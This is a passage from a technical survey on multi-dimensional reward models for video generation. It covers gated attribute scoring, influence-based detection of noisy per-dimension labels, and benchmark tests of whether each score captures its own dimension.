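This design also trains every head directly on the overall label. In the dog-and-fence pair with margins of +2, 0 and −1, the overall label "A wins" pushes the text margin up by 0.269 and the text label pushes it down by 0.269. With β = 0.5 the two pushes cancel, so the model learns nothing about text alignment from this pair. With β = 0.8 the net push is 0.161 downward, which is the right direction but only 60% as strong as the text label alone. *ReWorld* puts most of the weight on the separate losses. SMORM avoids this direct conflict because its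 overall label has its own head.

### Attribute scores first, then weights for each prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used the two kinds of label one after the other. Their model, ArmoRM, is no longer among the strongest reward models, but later work still borrows its design:

1. Start from an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on overall comparisons, remove its head and freeze its backbone.
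2. Fit a linear layer that predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and missing labels left out of the loss. The features don't change, so this is ordinary linear regression and runs on a CPU.
3. Correct each attribute score for verbosity.
4. Train a small network, the gate, to turn the prompt's features into 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The gate learns from overall comparisons, through a Bradley–Terry loss on the weighted sum, while everything else stays frozen.

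The gate can give safety a large weight for a prompt likely to elicit a dangerous answer and a small weight for an algebra question. Its weights depend only on the prompt, which avoids the inconsistent rankings that MJ-VIDEO's router can produce. Because the attribute layer is frozen, training the gate can't change what the attribute scores measure, but it also can't improve them.

The verbosity correction is needed because most of the attribute scores rise with length, and a gate without negative weights can't subtract that effect. Each score *s_k* becomes

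$$s'_k = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}},$$

with λ_k chosen so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. As a rough guide, if a score has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and the two vary equally, λ_k is about 0.6. The correction is the same for every prompt, so it also penalizes length when the user asked for a detailed answer. Nor does zero correlation on UltraFeedback guarantee zero correlation on other data.

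ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the overall model that supplied its backbone. Most of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 97.3, and Chat Hard, which rose from 65.1 to 76.8. Wang and colleagues didn't test the gate separately, so the gain could have come from the attribute labels, the verbosity correction, the additional comparisons or the gate.

Zhang and colleagues later added a similar gate to SMORM, which provides a partial test. With Mistral 7B and the smaller data, the plain mean of the attribute scores reached 79.9 and the gated version reached 89.0, so the weights matter a great deal. It's less clear that they need to depend on the prompt. The plain mean gives verbosity and correctness equal weight, and one well-chosen set of fixed weights might have gained nearly as much. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's 90.4 on the four main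 categories with 20,000 attribute examples instead of 585,000, although it used a newer backbone.

ArmoRM's advantage over its backbone doesn't carry over well to other tests. In results collected in *Diffusion Reward Models*, ArmoRM averages 62.3 on six newer measures, compared with 64.3 for the original overall model. Wang and colleagues also trained the same chatbot against each model, and it scored 71.5 on a conversation benchmark with ArmoRM and 73.6 with the overall model. Adding attribute labels and a gate can evidently make a reward model worse for some purposes.

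### Are attribute labels better than comparisons?

*Diffusion Reward Models* also compares types of labels, using models that have a frozen backbone and differ mainly in the data used to train the head. The first comparison varies the number of dimensions. A model trained on 19 attributes and 284,000 examples scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while one trained on five attributes and 240,000 examples scored 54.6.

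Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer set of dimensions, but the two models' training data also differ. The five-attribute model's examples all come from UltraFeedback. The 19-attribute model's examples come from eight datasets, including ratings of code and safety, and RewardBench 2 tests safety. A fairer test would keep the examples the same and remove attributes.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared a 70-billion-parameter model trained on all five HelpSteer2 attributes with one trained on helpfulness alone, using the same answers. The five-attribute model scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the helpfulness model scored 93.0, even though the team had chosen the weights for the five attributes by searching for the best RewardBench result. The other four attributes therefore added no measurable benefit for predicting overall preference with a large backbone. They may still be worth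 having if the developer needs the separate scores.

The second comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* is between attribute ratings and overall comparisons. The table shows the average over the six measures.

| Training labels | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings | 569,000 answers | 66.2 |
| Attribute ratings, half the data | 284,000 answers | 65.1 |
| Overall comparisons | 273,000 pairs | 65.8 |

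The comparison model scores 0.7 points higher than the attribute model trained on about the same number of examples. But each comparison contains two answers, so the comparison model learned from about 546,000 answers. If we count answers instead, it should be measured against the full attribute model, which scores 0.4 points higher. The models draw random samples when they score an answer, so their results vary between runs. Over ten evaluations, the full attribute model averaged 65.9 and the comparison model averaged 65.8.

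The two models are effectively tied, and the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of label is better in general. Performance differed slightly by task. The full attribute model was 1.3 points better at identifying correct answers on a set of questions with checkable solutions, while the comparison model was 0.5 points better at predicting human preferences.

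## Finding labels that are unreliable on one dimension

An example can have a reliable label on one dimension and an unreliable one on another. Suppose a rater gives video A from the dog-and-fence pair a fair mark for visual quality but the lowest mark for text alignment, even though the video shows a dog jumping over a fence and only the colour is wrong. Deleting the example would deprive the visual head of a reliable label, but keeping it would train the text head on an unreliable one.

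Wang and colleagues found that neither uncertainty weighting nor random weighting improved their five-score video model, and they looked for a way to treat unreliable labels separately. They scored how suspect each label in the VideoScore data was and found that examples with a very suspect label on one dimension usually looked fine on the others.

The raters' agreement also varied by dimension. In He and colleagues' trial on 100 videos before the main annotation, raters' scores matched 91% of the time on dynamic degree, 79% on visual quality and 57% on text alignment. But raters who give nearly every video the same score often match by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 for dynamic degree, 0.13 for text alignment and 0.09 for visual quality.

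### What an influence function measures

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Retraining the model for every example would answer this directly, but it would cost far too much. The estimate uses gradients instead. For a training example *x* and a test example *x′*, it is

$$I(x,x') = \nabla L(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x),$$

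where *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive value means that giving *x* more weight would lower the loss on *x′*.

Self-influence is the influence value when *x* and *x′* are the same example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains why it can reveal wrong labels. A correct label usually agrees with many other examples, so the model would predict it well even without training on it. A wrong label lacks that support, so the model has to adjust to that particular example to fit it.

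With several dimensions, the total loss is a weighted sum, so its gradient is a sum too. Substituting that sum for both gradients splits the influence into *K* × *K* terms:

$$\phi_{jk} = \lambda_j\lambda_k\,\nabla L_j(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_k(x).$$

The entry *φ_jk* measures how the training example's label on dimension *k* affects the model's loss on dimension *j* of the test example. Five dimensions give 25 entries. For example, one entry measures the effect of a text label on text predictions, and another measures the effect of the same label on visual predictions. Ordinary influence sums all 25, so it can't show which label caused the effect.

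Wang and colleagues keep only the diagonal, where *j* = *k*, because they need one score per label and argue that the other entries mostly reflect how the dimensions share parameters, not whether a label is sound. To check this, they summed each row of the matrix instead. This lowered the average Spearman correlation (multiplied by 100, like all correlations below) from 69.6 to 69.1 when they used the scores to remove data, and from 69.4 to 68.5 when they used them to reweight it.

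However, this test changed two things at once. If each dimension has its own weights in the final layer, the test's approximation makes the off-diagonal entries there zero, so the row sums had to come from the last two layers.

### The shortcut

Even approximating *H* takes a lot of computation for an 8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues reduce the calculation to a single multiplication by looking only at the final linear layer and replacing *H* with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out. The second simplification comes from TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020).

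Take half the squared error as the loss, and write *e_k* for the model's error on dimension *k*:

$$L_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_k\cdot h - z_k)^2, \qquad e_k = w_k\cdot h - z_k.$$

The gradient with respect to the head's weights is *e_k h*. Without *H*, self-influence is the inner product of this gradient with itself:

$$S_k = (e_k h)\cdot(e_k h) = e_k^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The model computes both the error and the features when it scores a video, so one forward pass over the training data is enough.

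The same steps work for comparisons. With a Bradley–Terry loss and a separate linear head for each dimension, the result is

$$S_k = \big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)^2\,\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2,$$

where *m_k* is the margin of the labelled winner on dimension *k*. If the model gives the labelled winner a margin of −2, the first factor is 0.78. If the margin is +2, it is 0.014.

### How a total hides a bad label

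In the final layer, with equal loss weights, the self-influence of the total loss is the sum of the five *S_k*. Consider two videos with features of the same length and these errors:

| | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree | Text alignment | Factual consistency | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.29 |
| Video E | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.20 |

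Ranking the videos by total puts E first, so a developer who removes one video would delete E, whose labels are all moderately surprising, and keep D, which has the worst single label. Wang and colleagues call this masking. Ranking by text alignment alone puts D first, with 2.25 against 0.64.

Masking matters only if examples with a suspect label usually have just one. To check, the team took the most suspect 0.5% of examples on each dimension. Together, the five sets covered 2.14% of the data. They would have covered 0.5% if they were identical and 2.5% if they didn't overlap, so most of the flagged examples were suspect on only one dimension.

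The sets still overlap much more than chance would predict. The first two together cover 0.88%, so they share about a quarter of their examples, while two unrelated sets would share about 0.5% of theirs. Some videos probably have bad labels on every dimension. The factor ‖*h*‖² also increases the overlap, because an example with a large feature norm gets a higher score on every dimension.

### Pruning and reweighting

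Wang and colleagues use the scores in two ways. Pruning removes the most suspect examples:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute *S_k* for every example and dimension.
3. On each dimension, flag the examples with the highest scores, such as the top 0.5%.
4. Remove every example with at least one flag, and train again on the rest.

This method finds bad labels one dimension at a time but discards the whole example. The team removed 2.14% of the examples, each with five labels, and by simple arithmetic more than three quarters of those labels had no flag. Masking only the flagged label, as developers do with missing labels, would keep the others, but the team didn't test this.

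Reweighting does act on single labels. It standardizes the scores on each dimension by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then turns the result *ŝ* into a weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat s/\tau}},$$

where *τ* sets how sharply the weight falls. With *τ* = 1, a label with an average score gets a weight of 0.5, a label two standard deviations above average gets 0.12, and a label five above gets 0.007. Finally, the method rescales all the weights so that their mean is 1. A low weight on video A's text label leaves the weight on its visual label unchanged, apart from this common rescaling.

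### What the two methods gained

The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings on the VideoScore test set.

| Method | Text alignment | Average of five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 50.61 | 68.26 |
| Pruning by influence on the total loss | 50.18 | 67.80 |
| Pruning by loss on each dimension | 50.76 | 68.67 |
| Pruning by self-influence on each dimension | 51.58 | 69.57 |
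| Reweighting by self-influence on each dimension | 52.49 | 69.38 |

Pruning by the total made the model slightly worse than no pruning, as expected from the masking argument. Scoring each dimension separately added 1.3 points with pruning and 1.1 with reweighting. Both methods improved all five dimensions, and did so again with a second backbone, where the average rose by about two points.

These gains are small. They are larger than the variation between training runs, but the test set has only 760 videos, and a correlation of 0.5 on that many videos has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Comparing two models on the same videos is more precise than that, but a different set of videos could still change a one-point gain noticeably.

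The pruning result is also weak because the dataset has no validation split, so the team chose the pruning ratio on 40% of the test split, about 304 videos. The best ratio was 0.1% for visual quality and text alignment and 0.5% for the other three dimensions, and removing too much pushed scores below the baseline. The paper doesn't make clear whether one model produced all five reported scores. If the scores come from models with different ratios, no single model has an average of 69.57.

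Reweighting avoids this problem because the team fixed *τ* at 1 in advance. The results hardly changed for values of *τ* between 0.5 and 5. With *τ* = 5, a label two standard deviations above average gets a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for an average label. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from a few labels with extreme scores.

### Is self-influence better than the error alone?

In the formula for *S_k*, only the squared error depends on the dimension. The other factor, ‖*h*‖², is the same for all five. On any one dimension, self-influence therefore ranks examples by squared error, weighted by the squared length of their feature vectors. Language models usually normalize their final features, so the weighting may have little effect.

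Including the Hessian wouldn't change this. For linear heads with squared-error loss, the Hessian is the same for every dimension except for scaling by the loss weight, so the exact final-layer score would still be the squared error times a factor common to all dimensions.

This makes the gap between the two kinds of per-dimension pruning hard to interpret. Pruning by loss averaged 68.67 and pruning by self-influence 69.57, although the two rankings should be similar. Either feature length helps identify bad labels, or a difference of 0.9 points can arise by chance. Xie and colleagues treat a related quantity, the distance between two outputs' features, as a distortion, and their NormBT method divides it out. A developer who wants a simple method could start with the squared error on each dimension and check whether multiplying by ‖*h*‖² changes the list of suspect labels.

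### The larger gain on GenAI-Bench

On GenAI-Bench, where people chose the better of two videos overall, accuracy rose from 64.27% to 70.16% with pruning and to 69.22% with reweighting. The improvement was much clearer than on the VideoScore test set.

Similar methods have shown the same pattern on text. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) removed the examples with the highest self-influence from the question-answering dataset Natural Questions. Removing 10% of the data lowered the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 64.0 to 63.1 on the dataset's own test questions. Removing 5% raised it from 20.6 to 23.5 on questions from a different dataset. They suggest that a test set from the same source contains the same systematic errors as the training data, so a model that has learned those errors scores better on it.

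However, the baseline in Wang et al.'s experiments was weak. He et al. (2024) trained the same backbone on the same dataset and reported an average correlation of 75.7 and a GenAI-Bench accuracy of 78.5%. Both the pruned and the reweighted model score well below these results. Some of the improvement may therefore make up for a training problem that a better set-up wouldn't have, and a stronger baseline might gain less from pruning or reweighting.

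### A large error can mean a hard example

A model's prediction can be far from a label that is correct. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog that jumps over a fence after a cat does, but the video shows the dog jumping first. A model that can't follow the order of events might predict a high text score where the rater correctly gave a low one. Pruning would then remove the kind of example the model needs to learn this.

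Wang and colleagues tested whether their scores find wrong labels by changing 10% of the labels on one dimension, leaving the others alone, and ranking the examples by *S_k*. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed label ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random ranking would give 50%. The results ranged from 95.6% for text alignment to 99.0% for visual quality.

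Even with figures this high, many of the flagged labels can be correct. A detector with an AUROC of about 96% might catch 90% of wrong labels while flagging 10% of correct ones. If 10% of all labels are wrong, half of the labels it flags will be wrong. If only 2% are wrong, that share falls to about 16%.

Planted errors may be much easier to find than real ones. In Natural Questions, Bejan and colleagues found 94% of planted errors among the 30% of examples with the highest self-influence. But among 205 examples that experts had checked by hand, none of those with wrong labels were in the top 20%. A random change often produces an absurd label, while a human mistake is usually plausible, and several raters may make the same one.

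Detection also depends on how difficult the task is. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports detecting over 90% of wrong labels on handwritten digits with less than 1% false positives. On chest X-rays, influence scores separated wrong labels from correct ones much less clearly. One likely reason, according to the paper, is that it used an approximation based on the last layer. Wang and colleagues' shortcut also uses only the last layer.

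Wang and colleagues accept that hard but correct examples can get high scores. They reply that the planted errors are known to be wrong, so the experiment shows that scores rise when a label really is bad. They describe self-influence as a measure of risk, not proof of an error, and consider it useful for deciding what to prune, reweight or show to a person. They also offer reweighting as the gentler option, because hard examples keep some weight. This is a reasonable defence of using the scores to decide what to check first, but it doesn't show how many of the pruned examples were worth keeping.

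A related experiment on text suggests that a substantial share of flagged labels can be real errors. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a single-score reward model on comparisons of chatbot answers. They measured how much each training label raised the loss on a small trusted set, rather than measuring self-influence. When people checked 100 flagged comparisons, they judged 47 to be mislabelled. That makes flagged comparisons worth reviewing, but deleting them automatically would also have removed 53 labels that people didn't judge to be wrong.

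### Correcting the labels by hand

Wang and colleagues also had people check the 1% of examples with the highest self-influence on text alignment, about 370 videos. Of these, 84.8% had the lowest possible text label, though many of them matched most of their prompt. For example, one video labeled 1 showed a knight on a horse, as requested, and the inspectors changed its label to 4.

The high share of lowest labels doesn't by itself show that raters were too strict. The model's error can be largest at the ends of the scale, so extreme labels tend to dominate any list of large errors. The corrections may also follow a different standard from the original labels. The raters in He et al. used only 1, 2 and 3, and 4 was added later for real footage and the very best generated videos.

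After retraining with the corrected labels, the correlation for text alignment rose by 1.01 points, from 50.61 to 51.62. The other four dimensions moved by about 0.3 points or less, two up and two down. Since the test labels follow the original standard, the gain suggests that some of the labels had been wrong before they were corrected. But automatic pruning gained about as much (0.97 points), and reweighting gained more (1.88 points). The team also didn't compare these corrections with correcting 370 randomly chosen labels.

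If a dataset keeps several raters' answers, their disagreement can also reveal unreliable labels, regardless of which samples are hard for a model. Zhai and colleagues trained one reward model on all kinds of samples and another on the same amount of data, but only from samples whose raters agreed. On action, accuracy with ties was 54.7% for the first model and 59.6% for the second. On motion effects, it was 67.7% and 68.7%. Their test set of 100 pairs is too small to show that the effect differs between the two dimensions.

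### Spending a small relabelling budget

Suppose a team can pay for 600 new judgments on one dimension. No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step follows from the evidence above or from the two papers cited in the procedure.

1. Choose the dimension with the least reliable labels. If several raters scored the same examples, compare their agreement after correcting for chance.

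2. Spend 200 judgments on randomly chosen examples, with careful raters who can't see the old labels. This measures how often the labels are wrong. If the rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The noisy labels can't provide this number themselves, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM*, a paper on correcting noisy feedback. If 70% of similar videos pass, for instance, it could be that 70% deserve to, or that all of them do and raters wrongly fail 30%.

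3. Rank the remaining examples by self-influence or squared error on that dimension. It's best to score each example with a model that didn't train on it, because a model can memorize a wrong label and then show only a small error. Average the scores over a few training runs. Use the same architecture as the final model, since Bejan and colleagues found that the top 10% of examples overlapped by 88% between two runs of one model but by only 42% between a smaller and a larger model.

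4. Spend 300 judgments on the top of the list, and mix these examples with the random ones so that raters can't tell which are under suspicion. Then compare the error rates. If 40% of the flagged labels are wrong and 10% of the random ones are, the ranking finds errors four times as fast as chance. If the two rates are similar, the list contains mostly hard examples, and the team should stop using it.

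5. Use the last 100 judgments for second opinions where a new label contradicts the old one. If both new raters agree, correct the label. If they disagree, mask the label on this dimension and keep the video's other labels. If the old label was right, keep it, because the model has something to learn from it.

6. Don't correct unchecked labels automatically. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data for chatbots and found that removing suspect comparisons generally worked better than reversing them. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and in other cases the prompt was too vague for either label to be reliable. If step 4 went well, give the remaining suspect labels a lower weight on this dimension only.

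7. Retrain with at least three random seeds, and compare every dimension with the model trained on the old labels. Include a test set from another source, because the original test set may share the errors that the team has just removed.

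## Testing whether each score measures its own dimension

A reward model can get 90% of test pairs right on visual quality and 90% on text alignment without having learned two dimensions. Suppose the labels for the two dimensions name the same winner in 80% of test pairs, with no ties, and the model gives one general quality score under both names. Suppose too that this score is always right on the agreeing pairs. On a conflicting pair, such as the dog-and-fence pair, it has to favour one video, so it is right about one dimension and wrong about the other. If it sides with each dimension equally often, its accuracy on each is

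$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

More generally, if the two dimensions' labels agree on a share *a* of the pairs, a single score's two accuracies can't add up to more than 1 + *a*, which is 180% here. A higher sum would prove that the model has more than one score, but a lower sum could come from one score or several.

### Accuracy on conflicting pairs

The most direct test is to keep only the conflicting pairs and count how often both scores are right. The general score in the example never gets both right. If two separate scores were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, both would be right on 81% of these pairs. Two random guesses would both be right on 25%. A result well below 25% means the scores move together.

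Separate accuracies can mislead, so it's important to count the pairs where the model is right on both dimensions. On pairs where visual quality and text alignment conflict, a general score that always matches visual quality gets 100% on visual quality and 0% on text alignment. A developer who looked only at the first figure would think the score worked well.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on AI judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. People had compared the answers on criteria such as completeness, factual accuracy and clarity. The open-ended part of the benchmark has 501 conflicts between two criteria across 206 prompts.

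| Judge | Average accuracy | Both right on a conflict | Prompts where it noticed a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 8.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 44.9% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a conflict as noticed if the judge picked different winners on at least one pair of conflicting criteria, even if it got them the wrong way round. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B into the reward model UnifiedReward-7B hardly changed its average accuracy but halved the share of conflicts it got right. Although the judge was asked about one criterion at a time, it picked the same answer for almost all of them.

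Xiong and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to training on overall preferences. Another judge fine-tuned from the same model improved slightly, to 20.4%, so the failure isn't inevitable. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and were judging text, so the results are weak evidence about current video reward models. They do show that average accuracy can hide the problem almost completely.

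### Every score against every label

The second test is a table with a row for each score and a column for each set of labels. Here are the general score and the two separate scores from the example, with accuracy over all pairs:

| | Visual labels | Text labels |
|---|---|---|
| General score | 90% | 90% |
| Separate visual score | 90% | 74% |
| Separate text score | 74% | 90% |

The visual score predicts the text label correctly on 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), because when the two labels conflict, it gets the text label right only if it gets the visual label wrong. Most papers report only each score's accuracy on its own labels, which is 90% in every case here. A model fails this test if its rows look alike, or if another dimension's score predicts a column's labels better than the score meant for them. All the cells should use the same pairs, because differences in the number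 of ties would also change the columns.

*VideoScore2* reports results for DeQA-Score, an image-quality scorer applied to single frames. On VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties excluded, DeQA-Score predicts the visual winner 69.6% of the time and the text winner 53.2% of the time. If its mistakes on visual quality are unrelated to text alignment, the visual and text labels agree on about 58% of pairs. This rough estimate suggests that conflicts are common in this benchmark.

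Accuracy on overall labels can't replace the table. *VA-Judger* (2026), which presents a reward model for video with sound, points out that a model can guess the right winner even when its dimension scores don't support the choice.

### Correlations between the scores

A developer can also compare the correlation between two of the model's scores with the correlation between the matching human labels. If the correlation between visual and text ratings is 0.3 for people but 0.9 for the model, both of the model's scores are probably measuring the same general quality.

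Smaller gaps need more care, because random errors by raters lower the human correlation. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, and the errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

If two dimensions had a true correlation of 0.5 and the human ratings of each had a reliability of 0.6, the ratings would have a correlation of only 0.3. A model whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 would then match the true correlation, but compared with the ratings it would seem to be mixing the dimensions.

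The model and the people also have to score the same outputs on the same dimensions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 language models that graded student essays. The models seemed to have at least as much halo as trained raters who had graded different essays on a different scale. When both graded the same essays on the same scale, the models showed no clear excess. Asking for each dimension in a separate call halved the halo, and this is easy to try with reward models that write out their scores.

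### The same video with different prompts

Developers can test for context leakage by scoring each video with its own prompt and then with several others to see how much its visual score changes. A useful measure is the spread of one video's visual scores across prompts, divided by the spread across videos for one prompt. A ratio of 0.05 is probably harmless, but at 0.5, a developer who filters videos by a fixed visual score cutoff would be filtering partly by prompt.

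VideoReward has zero leakage from the prompt into its visual and motion quality scores, because it computes both before the prompt appears. Liu and colleagues don't measure how much leakage occurs in models that compute every score from the last token.

Stability isn't enough, since a score that never changed would pass. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested language models as judges of text, using both irrelevant changes and changes that mattered. The judges that were stable under irrelevant changes averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to changes that mattered.

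The text score should fall when the prompt stops matching the video, for example when "red fence" becomes "blue fence" in the prompt for a video with a red fence. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on TempCompass, a set of 1,503 choices, each between two captions for one video. VideoReward's text score was higher for the right caption 69.5% of the time. VideoScore's was higher 40.1% of the time, counting ties as wrong.

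### Damaging one dimension at a time

Damaging one dimension should lower that dimension's score the most. Blurring a video should mainly lower its visual score, shuffling its frames should lower its motion score, and changing the prompt should lower its text score. The other scores may move a little, because heavy blur hides movement and a shuffled video can fail to match a prompt that specifies an order of events.

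Li, He and colleagues built 8,000 test pairs in roughly this way, each with an original video and a worse version. They made the worse versions using eight types of change, five of which each target a single dimension. They tested nine reward models, using the score for the damaged dimension wherever a model had one. The figures below show the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the original higher or, for human ratings, people preferred the original on the damaged dimension.

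| Change | Dimension | VideoReward | Best other reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments of the video put in the wrong order | Motion | 60.8 | 54.2 | 100 |
| 8 to 12 frames kept, each held until the next | Motion | 71.6 | 54.3 | 93 |
| Movement between fixed frames generated again | Motion | 84.7 | 75.2 | 100 |
| New video made from a prompt with one detail changed | Text | 74.1 | 78.9 | 98 |
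| New video made with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84 |

Reward models are nearly as accurate as people on the visual change, but far less accurate on the order of frames. Giving VideoReward more frames raised its accuracy on shuffled videos to only 66.1%. Training on pairs of this kind raised accuracy to 85–90% on new prompts, so a model of this size can learn the difference.

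This test uses only the score that should fall, so it would not detect a general score that falls after every kind of damage. A developer should therefore record all the scores for every edit. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for two of VideoReward's scores in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. For each of 120 edited videos, they made three versions with less movement: one that showed every second frame twice, one that showed every fourth frame four times, and one that froze the first frame. Then they checked which of the four versions scored highest.

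A random score would prefer one of the three damaged versions to the original 75% of the time. VideoReward's text score did so for 22% of the videos, and its motion score for 98%. The average motion score rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen versions. Removing movement therefore tended to lower the text score and raise the motion score. In a separate study that included some of the same source material, people preferred the originals to the two milder versions in 96% and 98% of votes.

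This is probably because VideoReward's motion quality covers both stability and amount of movement, and a frozen video is perfectly stable. The originals came from older editing models, whose output probably flickers, so holding frames would have removed flicker as well as movement. This may also be why VideoReward did much better on the held-frame videos in *IsoVRBench*, which came from a newer generator and had more visible jumps. It's safest to run these edits on videos from the generator that the reward model will be used to train.

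Each edit also needs an opposite, such as adding movement as well as reducing it. Li, Gao and colleagues trained their own reward model to prefer original videos to versions with less movement. Trained only on these pairs, it preferred the original to the mildest version every time, but to a randomly shaken version only 53% of the time, because it had learned to reward movement of any kind. Adding shaken videos to the training data raised that figure to 100%.

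When a score fails, it can help to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the reward model's features to check whether they contain the missing information. In the model that Li, Gao and colleagues started from, a probe could tell originals from frozen videos 96.2% of the time, but from the mildest altered version only 52.9% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on more examples didn't fix this, but adding the differences between neighbouring frames as a new input did. If the probe had also succeeded on the mildest version, the features would already have contained the information, and better labels for the head might have been enough. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses probes to test text reward models on six dimensions, and finds that the models often have difficulty capturing several at once.

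### Accuracy with and without ties

Accuracy with ties also tests whether a score's margins are small when people see no difference. A score fails this test if its accuracy is no higher than that of labeling every pair a tie.

Choosing the tie threshold on the test data slightly inflates every model's results, and choosing it on separate data avoids this. Some models also give so few distinct scores that they often tie by accident. VisionReward tied on 21% of the pairs in *IsoVRBench*. It ranked seventh of nine models when ties counted as wrong, but second when ties were excluded.

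### Results on VideoGen-RewardBench

VideoGen-RewardBench, with its 26,500 pairs from 12 generators, is the main public test with per-dimension labels for video. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies in percent, first with ties and then without:

| Model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 47.42 / 49.86 | 59.07 / 49.64 | 37.25 / 50.40 | 41.86 / 50.30 |
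| VideoScore | 47.41 / 47.72 | 59.05 / 51.09 | 37.24 / 50.34 | 41.80 / 50.22 |
| LiFT | 47.53 / 55.97 | 59.04 / 54.91 | 33.79 / 55.43 | 39.08 / 57.26 |
| VisionReward | 47.43 / 59.03 | 59.03 / 60.98 | 46.56 / 61.15 | 56.77 / 67.59 |
| VideoReward | 59.68 / 75.66 | 66.03 / 74.70 | 53.80 / 72.20 | 61.26 / 73.59 |

VideoReward is well ahead on every dimension, and it is the only model here that beats random scores on visual and motion quality when ties count. But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because the team used the average of VideoScore's five scores in every column, and VisionReward's single weighted total. Those two rows show how well one general score predicts each set of labels, not how well the models' separate scores do. VisionReward's total predicts the overall labels better than the labels for any single dimension, as a general score should. For LiFT, an older reward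 model that writes its scores as text, the team did use a separate score for each dimension.

VideoScore's result of about 50% is also surprising, since it reached 71.69% without ties on the older videos of GenAI-Bench. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to VideoScore's training data, which came mostly from early generators, and this is probably part of the reason. However, Li, He and colleagues later measured 61.1% for VideoScore on the overall labels of VideoGen-RewardBench, while their results for the other three models were within 1.5 points of those in the table. Some of the drop may therefore come from how Liu and colleagues ran VideoScore.

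VideoReward's results do not by themselves show that its scores measure separate dimensions. Its accuracies on visual quality and text alignment add up to 147.9%. If those labels agree on about 58% of pairs, a single score used for both could reach a total of 158%, because it could match both labels when they agree and one when they disagree.

*VidRouteBench* (2026) has somewhat better evidence, from 3,060 overall comparisons in the same benchmark. VideoReward's combined score correctly predicted 66.2% of them, while each of its three scores alone predicted between 52% and 60%. This improvement shows that the three scores aren't copies of each other, but averaging three noisy estimates of the same quality could also produce it, so this doesn't settle the question either.

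### Recognizing the generator instead of the quality

Li, He and colleagues also found a shortcut in VideoGen-RewardBench. They predicted the winner of each pair only from which two generators had made the videos, choosing the generator that had won more often in the rest of the data. This was right 77.4% of the time without looking at any video. Their results for current reward models, on overall labels without ties, are hardly better:

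| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 77.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 74.5% |
| VideoReward | 73.2% |
| VisionReward | 69.0% |
| VideoScore2 | 67.7% |

A model could do well here by recognizing the style of a good generator. That would help little in training a generator, because all the videos in a comparison would come from the same generator. The ranking is also weak evidence of how well a model judges motion, since UnifiedReward-2.0-8B is first in this table but close to chance on shuffled videos.

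### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 report results for separate dimensions. *WorldReward* (2026) includes 760 pairs of videos made to follow a given camera path, with separate labels for action, appearance and motion, and it counts a tie as a third possible answer. *VEFX-Bench* (2026), which covers video editing, includes results for EditReward, a model trained on image edits. EditReward's scores correlate negatively with human ratings on one dimension but are somewhat useful on another. *RewardVerse* tests 16 dimensions against human ratings, and uses the text labels of VideoGen-RewardBench to test its model on a dimension missing from the training data.

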